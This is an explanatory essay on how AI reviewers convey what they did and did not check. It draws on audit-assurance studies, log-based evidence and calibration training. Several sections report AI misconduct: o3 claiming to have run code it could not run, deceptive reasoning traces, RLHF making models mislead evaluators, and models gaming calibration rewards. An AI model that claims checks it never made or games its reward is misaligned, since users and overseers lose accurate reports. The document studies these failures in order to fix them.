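The investors noticed the difference but adjusted for it only about half as much as the auditors did. Everyone had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before continuing, so the investors had not overlooked the wording. The limited-assurance report also stated that such engagements are substantially narrower in scope. If people discount too little under those conditions, a line at the bottom of a chatbot's review will probably have less effect.

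The evidence for the unequal adjustment is modest (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test). The comparison also uses auditors' confidence as its benchmark, though Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that auditors aren't necessarily right. Nobody planted errors in the passage to see how many each kind of engagement would catch.

In the same study, with limited assurance, investors were about 0.9 points more confident than auditors that the passage was accurate, but only about 0.2 points more confident that it was complete. Readers may be less likely to assume that a reviewer has checked for missing information than for errors. That would be good news for the founder if it carried over to missing contracts.

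*The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level* (Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 436 nonprofessional US investors. When the sustainability assurance came in a separate report, participants got the two levels the wrong way round, considering the information more credible with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance. When it came in a combined report with the financial audit, the level made no difference. Bhaskar and colleagues' compulsory questions may explain why their participants did better, but the two experiments also used different materials.

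Numbers can also confuse readers. British and Dutch auditors must disclose their materiality threshold, the size of error they treat as important. A higher threshold usually means less work, because the auditor can ignore larger errors. In *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors’ decision making*, Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) showed 246 professional investors an audit report that disclosed a threshold of 4% of pre-tax income, a threshold of 10%, or no threshold. Disclosing a threshold had no effect on whether investors changed their stake. Those who saw the 10% threshold were slightly more likely to invest more, although it implied a less precise audit.

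These investors might have reasoned that a low threshold meant the auditors were worried about the company. Christensen and colleagues checked this by telling 91 more professionals in Britain directly whether the company's risks had changed. The threshold still made no difference to their decisions. Fewer than one in ten correctly answered questions about how the threshold relates to the auditor's effort and the risk of error.

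A chatbot's estimate that it had a 55% chance of missing a fatal flaw should be easier to understand, because it is a direct answer to the founder's question. Giving a label such as "analysis depth: 7" would repeat the auditors' mistake.

Longer explanations haven't helped much either. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012) describes an experiment in which German auditors and users of financial statements read either a bare audit opinion or one with the explanations that a revised standard required. The explanations did not shrink the expectation gap. Coram and Wang (2020) found in *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision* that adding a section on the matters that took most of the auditor's attention did not by itself change the gap.

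A specific warning can do more than a general one. In an experiment with 85 German bank directors, a separate section about doubts over a company's survival led to less favourable decisions. An explanation of managers' and auditors' responsibilities, which could have appeared in any report, made no significant difference. "I haven't seen your supply contract" is closer to the section about the company's survival than "AI can make mistakes", which resembles the general explanation.

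### Stated confidence and general warnings

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which the way an AI's certainty was framed changed how much people relied on it. It also cites work in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could make wrong ones more persuasive.

The change isn't always an improvement. Participants in research by Fregosi and colleagues rejected accurate advice when it sounded unsure, so a hesitant tone could lead the founder to dismiss a good review of her budget and any real flaw it reported.

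It matters which check a warning is about. Suppose users give the AI an 85% chance of catching a fatal flaw in the budget and the same chance of catching one in the contract, when the true rates are 90% and zero. A general warning might lower both answers to 65%. The average scrutiny gap would fall from 40 points to 20, even though users would now trust the budget check too little and still put a lot of trust in a contract check that never happened. A scope statement that lowered only the contract answer, to 10%, would cut the average gap to under 3 points.

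These figures are invented, and a real scope statement could backfire. Suppose the chatbot lists twenty things it examined and says only in line 21 that it did not check the contract. The founder may take the long list as further proof of thoroughness, as readers in earlier experiments trusted answers more when the explanations were longer. A short statement that begins with what the chatbot did not check seems safer. The centre could test this by adding such a statement to half of its clean reviews and asking clients separately how much they trust their budgets and their contracts. If trust in both falls equally, clients are treating the statement as a general warning.

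### Making the user think first

The software could make the founder do something before she accepts the review, instead of giving her more to read. Designers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), earlier research found that these steps can reduce overreliance on AI, but people often find the most effective ones frustrating.

In their main experiment, Ghosh and colleagues showed 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work.

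People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The abstract describes the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the experiment did not show that it works better than no exercise.

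A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict the first. People who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback compared with those who clicked "Proceed" (odds ratio 0.45). This may be a coding mistake, because the adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, and the adjusted model shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. If someone coded accurate answers as inaccurate, looking for assumptions raised the odds of accurate feedback by a factor of about 2.2. Until the researchers clarify this, the result is weak support for either view.

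The interviews show more clearly how the exercise might help. One of the 12 people the researchers interviewed skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When prompted to look for assumptions, this person realised that the AI seemed to be relying on information missing from the materials. The founder might notice the same problem if the software asked her what a clean review assumes about her wholesaler.

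User ratings would be a poor way to choose between these designs. Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

Another approach, in the spirit of Popper, is to have users write down, before they see the review, what would change their minds. The founder might write, "I'll drop this plan if more than one laptop in five needs repair, or if the wholesaler won't allow leasing." Ghosh and colleagues did not test this approach.

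Her list would make either problem harder to explain away, and she could also compare it with the scope statement. If the chatbot checked the repair rate but had no way to check the wholesaler's terms, she would know that one of her conditions hadn't been checked. The method can't help with a danger she never thought of, so she could ask the chatbot to suggest conditions before it reviews the plan. It also wouldn't help if she wrote conditions so extreme that nothing could meet them, such as a repair rate of 80%.

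### Claims of checks that never happened

A scope statement is useful only if it is true, and a language model generates its account of a review the same way it generates the review. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool to do so. When challenged, it defended the claim, and in one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

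Another user found that o3 claimed to have needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. A deliberate lie would make little sense, because most people would prefer the faster service. The user suggested that the model was improvising what a person with the same task might truthfully have written. If so, similar false claims are a risk in reviews, because human reviewers routinely write that they have read a document carefully, and a model can write the same thing when it hasn't.

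Other cases look more like deception. Halstead and Westover write that models sometimes claim to have completed tasks beyond their abilities, and that a model's reasoning trace often shows that the deception is intentional. In their example, they asked o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. The founder makes a similar demand when she tells a chatbot to check every figure. The chatbot may then review her figures more carefully, or it may only claim more firmly that it did.

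The descriptions of unseen figures in Alharbi's tests and ChatGPT's false reports of success to Allan Brooks are similar failures. All these cases involve models that are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models invent checks. But even a rare false claim in a scope statement is harmful, because the founder would take it as permission to skip that check herself.

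Honesty alone wouldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early method for training models to report their shortcuts, but *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* points out that models won't confess to behaviour they don't know is wrong. A model that misread the leasing clause could sincerely report that it had compared the contract with the plan. It may also be unable to say how likely it was to miss something, since that depends on how it performs across many plans, not on what happened in this one.

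### Why a software log is better evidence

When a chatbot opens a file or runs a calculation, ordinary software carries out the action and can record it. The model doesn't write that record, so it can't add a check that never took place. In their design for a workspace where people inspect an AI's reasoning, Conklin and North distinguish a tool's result, which is evidence about an action, from a rationale the model generates, which only states an approach. They propose that when some kind of evidence is unavailable, the interface should report that and stop instead of generating a substitute that looks like a measurement.

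A log is most useful for showing that a check did not happen. If the chatbot never received the contract, it could not have compared the contract with the plan, whatever it wrote afterwards. But a log entry for contract.pdf shows only that the software opened the file, and the model may still have overlooked the clause on page nine. Logs also omit reasoning that involves no tools, so an argument about customer demand could be excellent and not appear in the log.

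A full log could also mislead in the same way as a long scope statement, because forty lines of opened files and completed searches look impressive even if none of them concerned the main risk. The software could instead use the log to build a short scope statement listing the files the model opened and the calculations it ran. The model would add any documents that the plan mentions but nobody supplied. If the model claimed to have compared the contract with the plan, the software could require it to quote the relevant clause, then check that the quote appears in the file.

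Current products differ in how much they disclose about their output. The Connecticut centre's chatbot carries a general warning that its responses may be incomplete or inaccurate, and AAAI-26 labelled its AI reviews as AI-generated. The interfaces that developers use to build review tools also differ. Conklin and North report that OpenAI's interface provides summaries of a model's reasoning but hides the full text. The interfaces for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the reasoning text.

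Reasoning text is still the model's own writing and can leave out things that influenced the answer. It may help a developer spot that a model never considered the supply contract, but it is weaker evidence of a completed check than a tool's record. Companies also have a reason to keep it private, because others could copy it. A list of the files a chatbot opened reveals much less about how the model works, so a company could show the founder that list and keep the reasoning hidden.

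## How models could be trained to report their scrutiny accurately

A log can show which files a chatbot opened, but not how likely it was to overlook a clause in one of them. A model might learn to estimate that likelihood, but the usual training does little to reward accurate estimates.

### Why ordinary training favours the look of scrutiny

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to raise its predicted ratings. Someone who rates a review of the founder's plan sees the objections in it but not the flaw it missed. If raters prefer long, orderly reviews, training will make reviews longer and more orderly, whether or not those reviews catch more flaws.

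Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot wrong outputs. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
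|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the models' actual correctness. After it, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

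A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model received none of the stories. When they repeated the version based on chat preferences with full stories, a newer model and some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task.

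When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but higher reward still didn't come with lower accuracy. So the original result seems to have depended on the older model as well as the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain models on the other two tasks, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

These faults make the experiment a poor guide to how companies train chatbots to answer questions. But it may be a better guide to what would happen if a company trained an AI reviewer on user ratings. A founder rating a review that found no problems doesn't know whether her plan has a fatal flaw, much as the reward model lacked information about what happened in the story.

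*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports a conflict between ratings and accuracy. After RLHF, a model got a perfect satisfaction score on more than 80% of its responses, but on one of the benchmarks it also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric.

### Training critics on planted bugs

Raters can judge a review much better if they know where the flaw is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this idea to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticises code.

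Contractors first added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program, rating whether they reported the bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or dwelt on trivial ones. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

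CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to look for.

The critic also found problems in work that nobody had altered. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, then asked people to review the problems it reported. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated such answers without a critique, the figure was 6%.

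However, longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The reward also didn't depend on whether the critic could identify what it had probably missed. This kind of training can make reviews more thorough, but a user who gets a review that finds no problems still has to guess how good the critic is.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to check mathematical proofs and adds a second check on whether the problems the checker reports are real. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic first to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then to give feedback that helps another model correct its answers. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses verified labels to train a small critic to catch errors in how models read tables.

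Training a model on other tasks doesn't necessarily teach it to find errors. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model solved mathematics problems and judged its own answers. After learning from examples, it flagged only 11.4% of its wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers raised that to 21.2%, and the full method, which also rewarded accurate critique, raised it to 42.6%. However, the model became somewhat worse at recognising its correct answers.

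### Rewarding accurate confidence

Critic models don't seem to judge their own reliability well without training. *A-ProS* (2026) had three critic models suggest fixes for failed programs and state their confidence in each suggestion. On 200 programming problems, their calibration errors ranged from about 0.37 to 0.50, where zero is perfect.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model answers a question, considers how it might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

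c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, which the small-business centre could also use to score its clients' estimates. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The model maximizes its average reward by stating q = p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, the average would be −p(1 − p). Its maximum is zero, which it reaches when p is either 1 or 0. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

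In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model only for its Brier score, and its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. By the end of training, models that had learned to exploit such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

Keeping the reward for correctness but doubling the Brier penalty could also lead the model to give up on hard questions, because the average reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On one set of questions, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy collapsed on a second set and hardly changed on a third.

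RLCR avoids this by giving the two terms equal weight. On questions like those used in training, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was still much lower (0.21 compared with 0.46), but its confidence was far less reliable than on familiar questions.

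Models trained this way also tend to state the same few confidence values whether their answers are right or wrong, according to a later paper, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). A reviewer with this problem might say 60% after almost every review, which wouldn't help the founder choose which part of her plan to have a lawyer check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends first teaching the model to use a wide range of values, so that it has more to explore during reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

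All of these methods require knowing whether an answer was right. Nobody has an answer key for what a review of a real plan missed, but developers can create one by planting flaws in a plan.

### Rewarding what readers come to believe

A model can state an accurate number and still mislead people with the surrounding text, so two methods from 2024 based the reward on how a reader reacted.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had one model write ten replies to each trivia question. A second model, the listener, read each reply with the answer blanked out and decided from the wording whether to accept it. Replies ranked highest when the listener accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one, lower when it rejected a right answer, and lowest when it accepted a wrong one. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the higher-ranked replies.

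Five people then judged the model's answers to questions they couldn't already answer themselves. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model instead of 32, and 30 right ones instead of 31. The model had learned to hedge and to admit ignorance. Its correct answers also became more authoritative in tone, sometimes to the point of rudeness.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) worked with whole paragraphs, which are closer to a review. They first trained a model to attach confidence statements to its claims. To make the training examples, they generated many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model merge them into one that expressed more confidence in the claims that appeared more often.

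In the second stage, a simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer, so a probability of 80% produced a reward of −0.22 and 10% produced −2.30. The logarithm is another proper scoring rule, so the writer did best when its text led the reader to accurate probabilities.

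Human readers' forecasts were also better calibrated than those of people who read text from a model trained for factual accuracy. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to scientific questions and to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. But Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and asked them about the subject of the text. The founder differs from those readers because she knows her business and needs to judge what a review may have left out.

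### Rewarding an honest account separately

In OpenAI's confessions method, from December 2025, the model adds a report on its own conduct after its main answer, and the reward for the report's honesty is independent of the answer (*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, 2026). Admitting that it skipped half the contract doesn't reduce the chatbot's reward for the review. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

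The same paper warns that training one model to do both jobs could in theory make it worse at its main task. The paper's method instead puts the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does that task.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) proposes writing three reports from one record of an AI agent's work: one that overstates the work, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work but different scores for reporting. A chatbot's statement of what it checked could get its own score in a similar way. In the founder's case, if the log shows that the chatbot compared 12 of the contract's 40 clauses with the plan, "I checked the contract" overstates the work, while "I can't vouch for anything here" understates it. No one has yet tested whether such scoring makes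 reports more accurate without slowing the agent's work.

Honest reports would reduce false claims of having checked something, but they would not by themselves give the chance of a miss.

### A combined procedure

The procedure proposed below combines these methods with the small-business centre's test, in which the AI reviews a sound plan and a copy with one planted fatal flaw. Each method covers only part of the procedure.

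1. Prepare such a pair, and make harmless edits to the original too, so that signs of editing don't give the flaw away.
2. Set a random limit on effort, such as the number of calculations and searches allowed. Have the model review both versions under that limit in separate conversations.
3. If the review of the original is clean, have the model add a scope statement and an estimate, q, of the chance that such a review would have reported a fatal flaw if there had been one.
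4. Show that review to a real or simulated reader, and ask for the same probability. Call the answer b.
5. Check whether the review of the altered copy reported the planted flaw. Let x be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

The estimate has to come from the review of the original. A clean review of the altered copy has missed the flaw by definition, so a model scored on those reviews would learn to estimate 0% every time.

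The reward is:

x − ½(q − x)² − ½(b − x)²

The first term rewards the model for detecting flaws, the second for giving an accurate estimate, and the third for writing a review that leaves the reader with an accurate belief. The model would also lose a point for each serious flaw it reported in the original that wasn't there.

The half weights matter because, at full weight, the two penalties would add up to the doubled Brier penalty that led Tan and colleagues' model to give up on hard questions. With half weights and accurate estimates, the average reward at a detection rate of d is d², as in RLCR.

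Suppose the original is the founder's plan with a contract that permits leasing, and the copy is the same plan with a contract that forbids it on page nine. The model reviews the original and finds nothing serious. In one case, it estimates an 85% chance that it would have caught a fatal flaw, and its confident wording leads the reader to estimate 90%. In another, it estimates 30% and explains that it read only the first few pages of the contract, and the reader estimates 40%.

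| Estimates after the clean review | Reward if the altered copy's flaw was found | Reward if it was missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model 85%, reader 90% | 0.98 | −0.77 |
| Model 30%, reader 40% | 0.58 | −0.13 |

For example, the confident review that missed the flaw scores 0 − ½(0.85²) − ½(0.90²), or −0.77.

If a tight limit on effort means the model catches only 30% of such flaws, the confident version averages −0.24 and the modest one 0.09. If a looser limit lets it catch 90%, the confident version averages 0.81 and the modest one 0.51. Over many plans, the model should therefore learn to sound confident only when its review was thorough enough to justify it.

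*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a similar procedure. One model proposes as many errors in a solution as it can, and another learns to estimate the probability that each is serious. But if the first model proposes no errors, the solution automatically gets a rejection score of zero, whether the model searched briefly or exhaustively. The score therefore can't show someone who has received a clean review how thorough that review was.

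*ProCrit* (2026) rewards a critic of sarcasm-detection answers for scoring the answers accurately and for giving feedback that helps another model improve them. However, the accuracy reward encourages overconfidence because it changes in direct proportion to the critic's score. A critic that is 60% sure an answer is right gets the most reward on average by giving it the highest possible score. With a reward based on the Brier score, it would do best by reporting 60%.

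### How the training could go wrong

A model could still learn to search too little. With accurate estimates, raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% increases the average reward by 0.17, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. If developers also penalise long reviews to save computing time, the model may stop looking for the hardest flaws and accurately report a low chance of finding them. Doubling the detection term would make the average reward d + d², where d is the detection rate, so raising the rate from 10% to 20% would add 0.13.

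Another danger is that the model learns to spot signs that a flaw was planted. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size. If a reviewer catches 95% of planted flaws because the wording around them looks odd, it will learn to report a 95% catch rate, even if it catches only 60% of natural flaws. Its estimates would look perfectly calibrated in training but leave users with a scrutiny gap of 35 points.

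A model trained only on very subtle planted flaws might instead underestimate its chance of catching ordinary mistakes. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones in their data, which a person had already spotted once. Mixing in real errors from earlier drafts would help, though there would probably be too few to train on alone.

Simulated readers create a different problem if their errors are systematic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors in a grader from systematic ones, such as favoring a particular format or keyword. A model can learn to exploit only the systematic ones. Suppose the simulated reader always becomes more cautious when it sees the words "not checked". The reviewer could trigger this caution with a brief disclaimer in the last line, but real founders might skim past it and trust the review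 as much as before.

The judge in step 5 could have similar weaknesses. If it accepts "there may be contractual issues" as a report of the leasing clause, the model will learn to put that sentence in every review. Requiring the review to quote the clause and explain why it is fatal would make this harder. Developers should also regularly show reviews to new groups of people and retrain the simulated reader when its answers drift from theirs.

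The procedure also has to cover the founder's original mistake of leaving out the contract. In some pairs, the planted flaw should be in a document that the model doesn't receive. The model can't find that flaw, but it could earn partial credit for naming the missing document. Without these pairs, it would never be trained to give a low estimate when a document is missing, which was the most important reason for a low estimate in the founder's case.

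Even a model that avoids all these problems might be accurate only on the kind of work it practised on. Developers would probably start with proofs and programs, where they can confirm that a planted flaw is fatal. A wrong step in a proof is usually on the page, whereas a plan can fail because of something that isn't, such as customers' dislike of older laptops. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, which suggests that accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of work, although that experiment used a small model and stronger ones may generalise better.

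### What would count as success

The best test would use natural errors in fields that the training left out. Corrected work supplies ready-made pairs, such as a paper before and after a correction. The model would review the corrected version and state its estimate, and separately review the version with the error. The errors should have been discovered after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't remember them.

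The trained model should catch at least as many of these errors as the same model trained only to find flaws, and raise no more false alarms. Otherwise, it may have improved its estimates by becoming a worse reviewer. Its estimates should also be well calibrated.

A centre that has measured its reviewer could print the average detection rate for each type of flaw, such as 96% for budgets and 32% for contracts, without training anything. The model's own estimates are worth having only if they get a better Brier score than these averages, for instance because they differ between a two-page contract and a 90-page one.

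Finally, real users would read the clean reviews and say how likely each was to have caught a fatal flaw. Compared with people who read ordinary reviews, they should have a smaller scrutiny gap and be better at telling deep reviews from shallow ones. If the model's estimates are accurate but users say 85% whatever they read, the centre will have to change how it presents the estimates.
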